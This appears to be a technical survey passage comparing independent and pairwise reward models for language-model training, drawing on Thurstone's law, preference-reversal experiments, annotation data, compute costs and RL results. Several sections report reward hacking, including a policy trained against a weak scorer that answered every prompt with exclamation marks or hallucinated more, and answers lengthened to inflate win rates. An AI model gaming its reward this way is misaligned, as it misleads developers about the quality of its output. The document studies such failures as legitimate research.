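Here $x_{AB}$ is the share of judgements that favour A, converted into standard deviations of the normal curve (0 for 50%, 0.71 for 76%, 1 for 84%). The correlation $r$ measures how far the errors in the two impressions move together within one judgement. Solving for the share gives

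$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{S_A - S_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2r\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the simplest of the five cases that Thurstone worked out, the errors are uncorrelated and every specimen is equally ambiguous. The square root is then the same for every pair, and the Bradley-Terry model is this case with a logistic curve in place of the normal one.

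Thurstone's full law can describe preferences that a Bradley-Terry scorer can't, because some responses can be more ambiguous than others and the correlation can differ from pair to pair. But the square root in the law is never negative, so A wins more than half of the judgements exactly when $S_A$ is greater than $S_B$. Majority choices under the law therefore always follow the order of the values, and a good enough set of independent scores would be as accurate as the best pairwise rule. The dice that beat one another in a circle are an exception only because their faces don't follow a normal distribution.

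### What correlated errors do to the labels

Suppose two responses differ in value by 1 and each has a $\sigma$ of 1. The table shows how often people would choose the better response.

| Correlation between the two errors | Standard deviation of the difference | Judgements that favour the better response |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.73 | 72% |
| 0 | 1.41 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 84% |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 99% |

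Thurstone explained why the correlation $r$ between a person's errors in judging two specimens could be positive or negative. Someone in a generous mood sees a little more excellence than usual in both, so the errors are positively correlated and largely cancel when the two are compared. Contrast makes the correlation negative, because an unusually fine specimen makes the one beside it look worse. He expected contrast to be strong for lifted weights and shades of grey but slight for complex things such as handwriting and children's drawings, and he thought it safe to set $r$ to zero for those.

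Chatbot responses are also complex, but ordinary preference data can't show whether a correlation of zero is right for them. Thurstone calculated that estimating the dispersions and a shared correlation takes at least five items, with enough judgements of every pair to give a reliable preference percentage, but most preference datasets have only two responses per prompt.

How researchers collect labels affects whether the errors in two judgments are correlated. A person who judges two responses in one sitting brings the same mood and standards to both, so the resulting errors can cancel when the responses are compared. If two people each judge one response, those errors are independent. Side-by-side labels can therefore be more reliable than labels built from separate ratings, even if people value exactly the same things either way.

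This also affects the accuracy gap, because random label errors shrink it. For the pair in the table, labels are wrong 24% of the time with no correlation and 16% of the time with a correlation of 0.5. If every pair were like this one, a true gap of 5 points would be measured as 2.6 points with the 24% error rate and 3.4 points with the 16% rate. A larger gap on side-by-side labels therefore does not by itself refute the inner-value account.

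Thurstone wrote the law of comparative judgment for one observer who judges each pair many times. He thought it would also hold for a group, as long as the group was not "split in some curious way" over particular features of the things it was judging. Readers who disagree about whether a chatbot should be brief or thorough might be split in this way.

### Preferences that reverse when options appear together

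The best evidence for the comparison account comes from experiments in which people value the same options differently depending on whether they see them together. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 202 students how much they would pay for a CD changer, a player that holds several discs. One model held 5 discs and had 0.003% total harmonic distortion, while the other held 20 discs and had 0.01%. Hsee told everyone that lower distortion means better sound. Some students saw and priced both models, and others saw and priced only one.

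Half of the students also learned that distortion in most CD changers ranges from 0.002% to 0.012%. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) gives the average prices.

| What students knew about distortion | How they saw the models | 5 discs, 0.003% distortion | 20 discs, 0.01% distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that lower is better | Together | $228 | $204 |
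| Only that lower is better | Separately | $212 | $256 |
| Also the range on the market | Together | $222 | $186 |
| Also the range on the market | Separately | $222 | $177 |

When students didn't know the range, those who saw both models put a higher price on the one with cleaner sound, and those who saw only one put a higher price on the one with larger capacity. Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to judge alone. Most students have some idea whether 20 discs is a lot, but few know whether 0.01% distortion is good, so those who saw one model priced it by capacity. Those who saw both could tell which had the better sound. When students knew the range, they could judge the distortion figure without a second model, and the reversal disappeared.

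The other studies followed the same pattern. Hsee had 112 students set a salary for a programmer who had either high grades and little experience with a particular language or low grades and a lot of experience. Students who saw both candidates offered more to the experienced one ($33,200 against $31,200). Students who saw only one candidate offered more if that candidate had high grades ($32,700 against $26,800).

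An independent scorer judges one response at a time, but it is trained on thousands, so it can learn what range of length, politeness or detail is normal, much like the students who knew the range of distortion. It may still lack the range for a particular prompt. A scorer trained on few answers about boiling eggs may not have learned how precise such an answer can be, while a pairwise model gets one example if the second response is "six minutes".

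A single scale could still fit side-by-side choices despite the reversal. A scorer trained on the choices of students who saw both CD changers would give the 5-disc changer the higher score, which would disagree with the students who saw only one. Because the two groups' labels conflict, no single set of scores can match both, but neither could a pairwise model without knowing how people saw the options. Reading both responses becomes necessary only if the weight people give to a quality changes from one pair to another in a way that no scale can capture.

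### Choices that depend on the other options

Value can also depend on what else is on offer. In *Choice in Context* (1992), Simonson and Tversky showed people pictures and descriptions of five microwave ovens and asked them to choose one from a set of two or three. Sixty people chose between an Emerson and a more expensive Panasonic, both at 35% off. Another 60 could also choose a larger Panasonic at 10% off.

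| Oven | Share with two ovens | Share with three ovens |
|---|---|---|
| Emerson, regular price $109.99, 35% off | 57% | 27% |
| Panasonic, regular price $179.99, 35% off | 43% | 60% |
| Larger Panasonic, regular price $199.99, 10% off | – | 13% |

If each oven had a fixed value to each person, and people picked the one they valued most, adding an oven could never increase another oven's share. But the first Panasonic's share rose by 17 points, apparently because it looked like a good deal next to the larger one. The third oven gave people no new information, since everyone had seen all five before choosing. The increase was only just significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. Tversky and Simonson reviewed such findings in *Context-Dependent Preferences* (1993) and proposed a model in which an option's value depends on its context.

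Later researchers have questioned how general these effects are. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* cites several failures to replicate context effects, including the kind seen in the microwave experiment, and a debate about when the effects occur.

Effects of a third option, even if common, can't give a pairwise model an advantage on a test of pairs, because its input contains only the two responses being compared. These effects matter more when annotators rank between four and nine responses at once, as Ouyang and colleagues' contractors did. A preference for one response over another may then depend on the others in the list, and splitting the ranking into pairs discards that context.

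Earlier choices can influence people too. Simonson and Tversky had 100 people choose between computers with different amounts of memory. In the first few choices, extra memory cost $4 per kilobyte for one group and 50 cents for the other. Both groups then made the same two choices, at $2 per kilobyte. On average, 52% of the group that had seen the higher price chose the computer with more memory, compared with 18% of the other group. Previous pairs could affect an annotator working through a long queue in the same way. Neither kind of reward model receives those pairs as input, so the effect acts as noise in the labels for both.

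### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

Unlike CD changers that differ on two numbers, chatbot responses differ in many ways that are hard to count. Direct evidence about responses requires people to rate and compare the same ones. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues had annotators rate two responses shown together and then choose between them.

The helpfulness ratings agreed closely with the preferences. The difference between two responses' ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength and direction of the preference. When annotators strongly preferred one response, the ratings differed by 3 or 4 points in 93.4% of cases. When they slightly preferred one, the ratings most often differed by one point (58.0%).

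This supports the inner-value account less than it seems to. The annotators rated each response with the other in view, so the ratings were not separate in Hsee's sense. They stated a preference straight after rating, and most people would try to make it match their ratings. Wang and colleagues also averaged several annotators' judgements, which removes much of the disagreement that individual choices would show.

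The disagreements between ratings and preferences don't clearly favour either account. Annotators often preferred one of two responses with equal ratings, but a coarse scale is enough to explain this, since a reader who values the responses at 3.2 and 2.8 might give both a 3 and still prefer the first. Cattelan also mentions that comparisons can separate items that people would put in the same category. In 7.4% of the data, the ratings differed by at least a point but the overall preference was a tie, which Wang and colleagues attribute to disagreement among annotators. Pairs where people rate one response higher but reliably choose the other would support the comparison account.

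*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) describes a case in which rankings and ratings conflicted. The annotators who ranked two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull. But the denser response received a low rating, partly because it was dense and partly because it didn't seem to follow the instructions, while the dull one received an average rating. Density therefore helped the response in the comparison and hurt it in the rating. Different tastes could also explain the conflict if different people did the rating and the ranking.

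Annotators who ranked responses also generally wrote longer explanations than those who rated them, and analysed the differences between responses in more detail. For short, simple answers where one was plainly right and the other wrong, both groups gave much the same reasons, and the ratings were far apart. Hsee's hypothesis would predict this, because a reader who knows the answer can easily judge whether a single response is correct, while a quality such as "a bit unnatural" may be noticeable only beside a more natural response.

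Wang and colleagues also tried deriving preferences from ratings by comparing the scores of two responses. In early experiments, these preferences worked less well for training Bradley-Terry models than preferences people stated directly. Wang and colleagues suggest that people have different expectations when they rate responses individually than when they rank them. Ties and coarse ratings could be a simpler explanation.

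### Consistency and cost

Comparisons were more consistent than ratings in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study in which experts made aesthetic judgements both ways. The correlation between one expert's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. Individual experts' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and the share of their ratings at the top or bottom of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%.

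Differences this large in how people use a scale would cause errors when different people rate the two responses. A strict rater might give the better response a 3 while a lenient one gives the worse response a 4. When one person compares both, their strictness affects both judgments equally and cancels out, as a generous mood does in Thurstone's law. The greater consistency of comparisons is therefore compatible with the inner-value account.

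Comparisons can be inconsistent too. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, individual experts called between 0% and 25.7% of comparisons ties, and those who called more ties agreed less with the group. In HelpSteer2, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. They also rated the second response more helpful in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that people may favour what they read last. Because the annotators saw both responses before rating either, a recency effect could have influenced the ratings as well.

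Agreement statistics for the two kinds of label are hard to compare. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.878 for preferences and 0.791 for helpfulness ratings, but the kappa for the raw preferences was only 0.489. It rose to 0.843 after they filtered out outlying judgements, as they later did for HelpSteer3-Preference, and to 0.878 after they also dropped ties. Some of the apparent advantage of preferences therefore comes from filtering.

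Annotators for *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of instruction following, took about 180 seconds on average to compare two responses. Four people judged each pair, so each label took 12 minutes of work. Rating the two responses separately would be faster only if each rating took under 90 seconds. Rating is more likely to save time when a prompt has more responses. At the same speed, one annotator would need 84 minutes to compare every pair among eight responses.

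Ratings can also show whether a person likes the items at all, which comparisons can't. Cattelan points out that two people can make the same choices even though one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. For the same reason, researchers can pool comparisons from two studies on one scale only if the studies share at least one item.

### What each account predicts for the accuracy gap

If people value each response on its own, as the inner-value account holds, a pairwise model's advantage comes from learning or measuring those values better. It may spot a bug more easily when it sees a second program, or its errors on the two responses may cancel. A better independent model could close the gap. Once researchers correct for label noise, the gap should be about the same whether the labels come from ratings or from choices.

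If people judge responses by comparing them, the gap should be larger on labels from side-by-side choices, especially when responses differ in a quality that is hard to judge alone. The pairwise model sees both responses, as the annotator did, while the independent model has to predict how a response will compare with one it can't see. Some of the gap would then come from how researchers collected the labels, and it would shrink if they collected them differently.

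Published results so far give little support to the idea that people judge responses by comparison, though they don't test it directly. Song and colleagues' pairwise judge beat their generative scorer on RM-Bench, where the labels don't come from side-by-side choices. DeepSeek's pairwise model lost to its Bradley-Terry scorer on human votes between responses shown side by side.

If side-by-side viewing changes what people prefer, a more accurate pairwise model may only be better at reproducing that change. An annotator might mark down a sound answer because a more confident one sits beside it, and a model that reads both could learn to do the same. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein writes in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018) that the experiments leave open whether either way of evaluating is reliable. Chatbot users usually read one answer at a time, so separate ratings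 may be closer to their experience. But a user who reads only one answer may miss a false claim that a second answer would have exposed.

### An experiment that could separate the accounts

Testing the two accounts requires separate ratings and side-by-side choices for the same pairs of responses. One group of annotators would rate responses from 1 to 7, with each person seeing only one response to any prompt. Hsee and colleagues note that someone who rates two options in turn may remember the first while rating the second. A second group would see both responses in random order and choose one. A third would see both and rate each, as in HelpSteer2. Comparing the third group with the first would show the effect of seeing both responses, and comparing it with the second would show the effect of choosing instead of rating.

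Researchers would then train four models, all starting from the same language model. They would train an independent scorer and a pairwise model on the separate ratings, and another of each on the side-by-side choices. For the models trained on ratings, the response with the higher average rating would count as chosen. Either all four models would write out their reasoning or none would. Each would judge pairs of responses to new prompts, and researchers would measure its accuracy against both sets of labels. Ties would get half credit, and the pairwise models' verdicts would be averaged over both orders of the responses.

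| Result | Inner-value account | Comparison account |
|---|---|---|
| Majority choices against average separate ratings | They agree, apart from noise | They conflict on some pairs, mostly where a quality is hard to judge alone |
| Accuracy gap after correcting for label noise | About the same on both sets of labels | Larger on side-by-side choices |
| Scorer trained on separate ratings, tested on side-by-side choices | As accurate as a scorer trained on choices, if the labels are equally reliable | Less accurate |
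| Pairwise model trained on side-by-side choices, tested on separate ratings | Keeps any lead over the scorer | Loses some or all of its lead |

The gaps on choices and ratings can be compared only after correcting for noise. Suppose the gap is 4 points on the choices and 3 on the ratings. Researchers could split each group of annotators in half, make labels from each half and check how often the halves agree. If they agree on 82% of pairs for choices and 68% for ratings, the formula used earlier gives shrinkage factors of 0.8 and 0.6. Dividing each gap by its factor gives a true gap of 5 points for both, as the inner-value account predicts.

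The outcome could also fall between the two accounts. Even if people's choices conflict with their ratings, a scorer trained on the choices might do as well as the pairwise model trained on the same choices. This would mean that seeing both responses changes what people value, but their side-by-side preferences still fit one scale.

The test would have to be large. If two models disagree on 12% of pairs, the standard error of the gap between them is about 0.7 points on 2,400 pairs. The difference between two such gaps has a standard error of about 1 point if the gaps are independent, so a 2-point difference would be barely detectable. With five choices per pair at 180 seconds each, those labels alone would take 600 hours, and the ratings and training data would add to that.

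A smaller addition would test Hsee's explanation. Before rating a response, some annotators in the separate group could read several other answers to the same prompt, excluding the one it is paired with. This would give them a sense of the range of possible answers, as the market range did for the students pricing CD changers. If their ratings then agreed more closely with the side-by-side choices, the range would be the information they had lacked, and giving an independent scorer the same example answers might close part of the accuracy gap.

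## What the accuracy gap is worth in training and selection

A developer can choose a reward model without settling how people form their preferences, because the practical concerns are the quality of the resulting answers and the compute used for judging. Pairwise models often match human judgments better, but independent scorers remain in wide use because they take little compute and produce one number per response, which reinforcement learning needs. Converting a pairwise model's comparisons into such numbers takes compute and can add errors.

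### Counting the judgements

With 100 candidate responses to one prompt, an independent scorer runs 100 times. A pairwise model that compares every pair runs 4,950 times, or 9,900 if it compares each pair in both orders to cancel the order effect. Each comparison also processes more text because it includes two responses. If the prompt has 200 tokens and each response has 400, the scorer processes 60,000 tokens in total, and the pairwise model processes 4.95 million even if it compares each pair only once.

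Several schemes use fewer runs.

| Scheme | Runs for 100 candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent scorer | 100 | A score for each response |
| Every pair | 4,950 | A win rate for each response |
| Knockout tournament | 99 | One winner and a coarse order for the rest |
| One reference response | 99 | Each response's chance of beating the reference |
| General Preference Model | 100 | A vector for each response, from which simple arithmetic gives every comparison |
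| Joint model | 1 | A score for each response, which can depend on the earlier ones |

In a knockout tournament among 100 candidates, the winner needs up to seven wins in a row. If the judge is right 80% of the time in each round, the best response has only a 21% chance of surviving seven rounds. Its actual chance is higher because most early opponents are weak, but one wrong verdict still eliminates it. If every pair were compared, the same error would make it lose only one of its 99 comparisons.

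A single reference has a different weakness: responses much better than the reference can get almost equal rewards. For example, two responses with Bradley-Terry scores 3 and 5 points above the reference beat it 95% and 99% of the time, although the better one would win 88% of direct comparisons between them. Song and colleagues point out that earlier work on this shortcut did not measure how much performance it loses.

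Training needs a reward for every response, so a plain knockout tournament is not enough. RRM, a pairwise judge that reasons in writing, compares each response with four sampled rivals. Song and colleagues count 32 comparisons for a group of eight responses, while their independent scorer needs eight runs. Comparing every pair once would take only 28, so sampling rivals saves compute only in larger groups.

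The joint model saves the most computation when the prompt is long, because it reads the prompt only once. If the prompt has $P$ tokens and each of $N$ responses has $R$, separate scoring reads $N(P+R)$ tokens and joint scoring reads $P + NR$. Yang and colleagues measured a speed-up of up to 3.9 times with four answers to a question about a video, where the video takes up most of the input, and about 2 times for images. With the 200-token prompt and four 400-token responses, joint scoring would read 1,800 tokens instead of 2,400, a much smaller saving. Yang and colleagues tested the joint model's speed with up to 16 responses but its accuracy with no more than four.

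### What accuracy buys in best-of-N selection

A rough calculation shows what an accuracy gap is worth when the reward model only has to pick a response. Suppose the quality of the responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution, and the reward model rates each response with a normally distributed error. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between its ratings and the true quality. The share of random pairs that it orders correctly, $a$, and the average quality of the response it picks from $N$ candidates, $G$, are then

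$$a = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}, \qquad G = \rho\, m_N$$

Here $G$ is in standard deviations above the average response, and $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.42 for eight draws. At 75% accuracy, $\rho$ is 0.71 and the response selected from eight is 1.01 standard deviations above average. At 80% accuracy, $\rho$ is 0.81 and the selected response is 1.15 standard deviations above average.

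The less accurate model can also reach 1.15 by choosing from 12 responses instead of eight. An independent scorer would need 12 runs to do this, while a pairwise model comparing all pairs of eight would need 28. But the developer has to generate four more responses, which may take more compute than judging them. If the pairwise model chose from 100 responses, the scorer would need about 300 to match it. The calculation may also understate the pairwise model's advantage, because a response's win rate averages many verdicts and can be more reliable than any one of them.

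Real models follow the same general pattern. Yang and colleagues list both kinds of accuracy for 15 models on their video benchmark, and across those models the correlation between accuracy on pairs and accuracy at picking the best of four responses is 0.88. As on the RMB benchmark, a model that is slightly less accurate on pairs can still be better at picking the best response.

### Turning verdicts into rewards

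The usual way to turn comparisons into a reward is to average each response's results against the others in its group. The table shows invented probabilities from a pairwise judge for a group of four responses, A to D, and for the same group after a stronger response, E, replaces D.

| Response | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Beats D | Reward with D | Beats E | Reward with E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
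| A | – | 55% | 70% | 60% | 0.62 | 50% | 0.58 |
| B | 45% | – | 75% | 80% | 0.67 | 30% | 0.50 |
| C | 30% | 25% | – | 50% | 0.35 | 20% | 0.25 |
| D | 40% | 20% | 50% | – | 0.37 | – | – |
| E | 50% | 70% | 80% | – | – | – | 0.67 |

In the original group, B has the highest reward even though the judge slightly prefers A to B, because B does better than A against D. When E replaces D, B's reward falls from 0.67 to 0.50 and A overtakes it, although both texts and the judge's preference between them are unchanged.

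The conversion rule matters too. If only whole wins count, as in Yang and colleagues' tests of generative judges, A has three wins to B's two in the original group. Zhang and colleagues average the log-odds instead of the probabilities.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm in several of these studies, subtracts the group's average reward, so an independent scorer's training signal also depends on the group. In the example, the average is always 0.5, so GRPO would make B more likely in the original group and have no effect on it in the new one. A scorer's signal for B could shift in the same way. But if the scorer rates A above B, replacing D can't put B ahead of A.

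### Scorers and judges on MMLU-Pro

Song and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with different reward models and tested it on parts of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. The model being trained, called the *policy*, got 47.9% of the questions right before training. Training with IRPM, their generative scorer, raised this to 54.0%, higher than with the pairwise judge RRM or the Bradley-Terry scorer Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. IRPM overtook RM-R1, another pairwise judge, only when it scored each response four times, which raised the policy's accuracy to 56.6%.

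They also timed three reward models built on Qwen3-32B, using the same hardware.

| Reward model | Training the reward model | Reinforcement learning | Judging time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry scorer | 21 hours | 38 hours | 133 seconds |
| IRPM, independent | 82 hours | 47 hours | 210 seconds |
| RM-R1, pairwise | 60 hours | 108 hours | 560 seconds |

IRPM takes 22 hours longer to train than RM-R1 but saves 61 hours in one reinforcement learning run, and the saving repeats each time a developer reuses the reward model. The version that beat RM-R1 doesn't have this advantage, at least by number of model runs, because it scores each response four times. That takes 32 model runs per prompt, which Song and colleagues describe as the same budget as the pairwise judges.

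Training with independent scoring came close to the results of training with known answers. IRPM raised the larger Qwen2.5-14B from 53.3% to 65.0% on MMLU-Pro and from 31.3% to 44.9% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Training with the correct answers, on four times as much data from the same source of questions, had given 66.6% and 43.4%. Both tests have right answers, so they don't measure whether people would prefer the trained model's writing.

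### Joint and separate scoring

Yang and colleagues used GRPO to train Molmo2-4B, a small model that answers questions about images and videos, on 50,000 open-ended prompts. The policy wrote four responses to each prompt, and a reward model scored them together or separately. GPT-4 then judged the trained policies on three tests.

| Policy | WildVision win rate | LLaVA-Bench score | MMHal score (0 to 6) |
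|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.6 | 92.4 | 3.98 |
| Trained with joint scores | 60.2 | 97.0 | 4.25 |
| Trained with separate scores | 55.8 | 91.6 | 4.17 |

The joint scores clearly led to a better policy, but the two runs differed in more than how the responses were scored. With joint scoring, Yang and colleagues updated all the policy's weights, using a learning rate of 0.00001 and a drift penalty of 0.05. They tried four setups with separate scoring, and none used those settings. The one in the table updated only a small set of added weights, at half the learning rate.

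Two of the four setups with separate scoring led to *reward hacking*, where the policy learns to produce outputs that the reward model rates highly but people would not. One policy answered every prompt with repeated exclamation marks. The other policy's hallucination rate rose from 39.6% to 52.1%. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference between separate and joint scoring to the fact that joint scoring compares the candidates instead of giving them absolute scores.

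That explanation is incomplete, because GRPO already makes separate scores relative by comparing each one with the group average. A simpler explanation is that the separate scorer was poor. The one built on Molmo2-4B for the accuracy comparison had probably trained badly. A policy trained against such a scorer can exploit its many errors, whether or not the scorer reads the responses together.

### Longer answers on AlpacaEval

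Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with their General Preference Model and with Bradley-Terry scorers. They used two methods, SPPO and their own General Preference Optimization (GPO). Both raise the probability of responses that do well against the policy's other responses. After each of three rounds, GPT-4-turbo compared the policy's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0 with its own. The benchmark gives a raw win rate and a *length-controlled* one, which corrects for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers. The table shows the results after the third round.

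| Reward model size and method | Raw win rate, Bradley-Terry | Raw win rate, vectors | Length-controlled, Bradley-Terry | Length-controlled, vectors | Average length, Bradley-Terry | Average length, vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.1 | 45.6 | 40.0 | 36.1 | 2,136 | 2,498 |
| 2B, GPO | 44.2 | 48.3 | 42.2 | 37.7 | 2,151 | 2,582 |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.9 | 41.6 | 42.6 | 39.5 | 1,948 | 2,385 |
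| 8B, GPO | 38.6 | 41.5 | 40.4 | 39.0 | 1,969 | 3,249 |

In the 12 comparisons between the two kinds of reward model across all three rounds, the vector model always gave a higher raw win rate and longer answers, but it gave a lower length-controlled win rate in 10. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the raw win rates. The length-controlled results suggest that much of the gain came from longer answers. In the last row, the policy trained with the vector model writes answers 65% longer than the policy trained with the Bradley-Terry scorer, and its raw win rate is 3 points higher.

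The training method may be partly to blame. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of vector model but waits to combine its output into one reward. For each pair of numbers in the vector, which may stand for one quality, the method measures how well a response does against the rest of its group. It then rescales the results, so that no quality counts for more just because its numbers are larger, and adds them up. If one quality starts to account for most of the differences between responses, the program lowers its weight and strengthens the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

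With an 8-billion-parameter vector model, this method reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.5% with an average answer length of 1,600. Ordinary GRPO with a Bradley-Terry scorer of the same size reached 41.9% with an average answer length of 1,893. The reward model and the algorithm both changed, so the 14.6-point gain can't be credited to either one alone.

### Comparing in training as well as in use

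Pairwise-RL, the training method of Xu and colleagues, does not convert win rates. Before training, the initial policy generates several responses to each prompt, and an independent scorer selects one as the reference. During training, the pairwise model compares each new response with that reference in both orders. The response's reward is the average probability that it is better than the reference. The reward model therefore performs the same task in reinforcement learning as it did in its own training.

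The pairwise model was more accurate than an independent scorer by 3.7 points on familiar prompts and 3.5 on unfamiliar ones, but less accurate by 0.3 on RewardBench. A 70-billion-parameter policy trained with Pairwise-RL scored 52.3 overall on ByteDance's internal tests, compared with 50.9 for one trained with ordinary proximal policy optimisation. The Pairwise-RL policy did better on six of eight public tests, by as much as 4.0 points on KOR-Bench, a reasoning test. It did worse on the other two, losing 1.5 points on coding.

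These gains may come from comparing against a reference as much as from reading two responses together. The reward can't go above 1, so a response that already beats the reference easily gains little by exaggerating whatever the judge likes. Xu and colleagues say this reduces reward hacking. An independent scorer could offer the same protection by scoring the response and the reference separately and putting the difference through the logistic function. Xu and colleagues give this formula but report no policy trained with it.

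Xu and colleagues tried to transfer the pairwise model's judgement to an independent scorer. They needed this for the value model, a second network that estimates the final reward while a response is still incomplete. The policy trained this way did worse in five of six categories than when the value model could read the reference. They attribute this to the difficulty of imitating a direct comparison with two separate scores. The loss they used may also have contributed, because it trains the difference between the two scores to match the pairwise model's probability. For two identical responses, that probability is 50%, but the difference between their scores is always 0.

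The choice of reference also affected the result. With a smaller policy, the overall score was 39.2 when the reference was a single random answer, 41.7 when it was the best of 30 and 41.2 when it was the best of 50. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop between 30 and 50 to the independent scorer being unreliable at the top of its range. The best-of-N calculation above assumes that errors are no larger for unusually high scores, so more candidates always help there. The drop is only half a point, so it could also be due to chance.

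### A compromise in production

Some developers use both kinds of model for different jobs. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained an independent scorer and a pairwise classifier, both from Llama 3.1 70B, on preferences between responses. The scorer guides reinforcement learning. When evaluating a new chat model, Meta calculates its win rate with both reward models to limit reward hacking.

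The scorer suits training because reinforcement learning needs a reward for every response the policy writes. The pairwise classifier suits evaluation, which can compare one answer from the new model with one from the old model for each prompt. The classifier also gives a partly independent check on the scorer. If the policy has learned to exploit a quirk of the scorer, its win rate should rise more when the scorer judges it than when the classifier does. The check would miss any mistake that both reward models picked up from their shared base model or training data.

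Seven of the eight models that Meta deployed increased user engagement in week-long controlled tests. Nie and colleagues also changed the training data and many other things between versions, so the increases are weak evidence about the two reward models.

### Does higher accuracy produce a better policy?

LMArena built the Preference Proxy Evaluations benchmark to test whether more accurate reward models train better language models. It trained a language model with different reward models, put the resulting models on Chatbot Arena and collected votes from visitors. Reward models with higher accuracy on the benchmark tended to produce models that people preferred. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly with the results of best-of-N selection. When they used the reward models in proximal policy optimisation, they also found that the reward model and the policy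 should descend from the same base model.

These studies mainly concern independent scorers, whose accuracy varies by much more than the few points that usually separate a scorer from a pairwise model in a controlled comparison. A correlation across that wide range doesn't show that a 3-point gap matters.

Smaller comparisons give mixed results. RRM is 1.4 to 5.8 points more accurate than IRPM on all four benchmarks for which Song and colleagues list both, yet IRPM produced the better policy. RRM's rewards came from comparing each response with only four sampled rivals, so converting comparisons into rewards may have cancelled its advantage. RM-R1 is also more accurate than IRPM on those benchmarks, and IRPM needed extra samples to overtake it.

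Zhang and colleagues report a larger accuracy gap, with their 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry scorer 15.7 points more accurate on RewardBench than their 2-billion-parameter one. After three rounds of SPPO, the policy trained with the larger scorer had a length-controlled win rate 2.5 points higher, but after three rounds of GPO it was 1.8 points lower. In the GRPO runs of Umer and colleagues, training with the larger Bradley-Terry scorer gave a win rate 2.1 points higher. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of up to 1.8 points, so none of these differences is clearly more than chance.

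The same comparison fits poorly with the advice about lineage. The smaller scorer comes from Google's Gemma family and the larger one from Meta's Llama family, like the policy, so the larger scorer should have had two advantages. Lineage may matter less with SPPO and GPO, which differ from proximal policy optimisation. It could matter in the experiment by Song and colleagues, where the Skywork scorer that lost to IRPM comes from Gemma, while IRPM and the policy both come from Qwen. A developer who replaces a scorer with a more accurate pairwise model from another family could therefore end up with a worse policy as well as using more compute.
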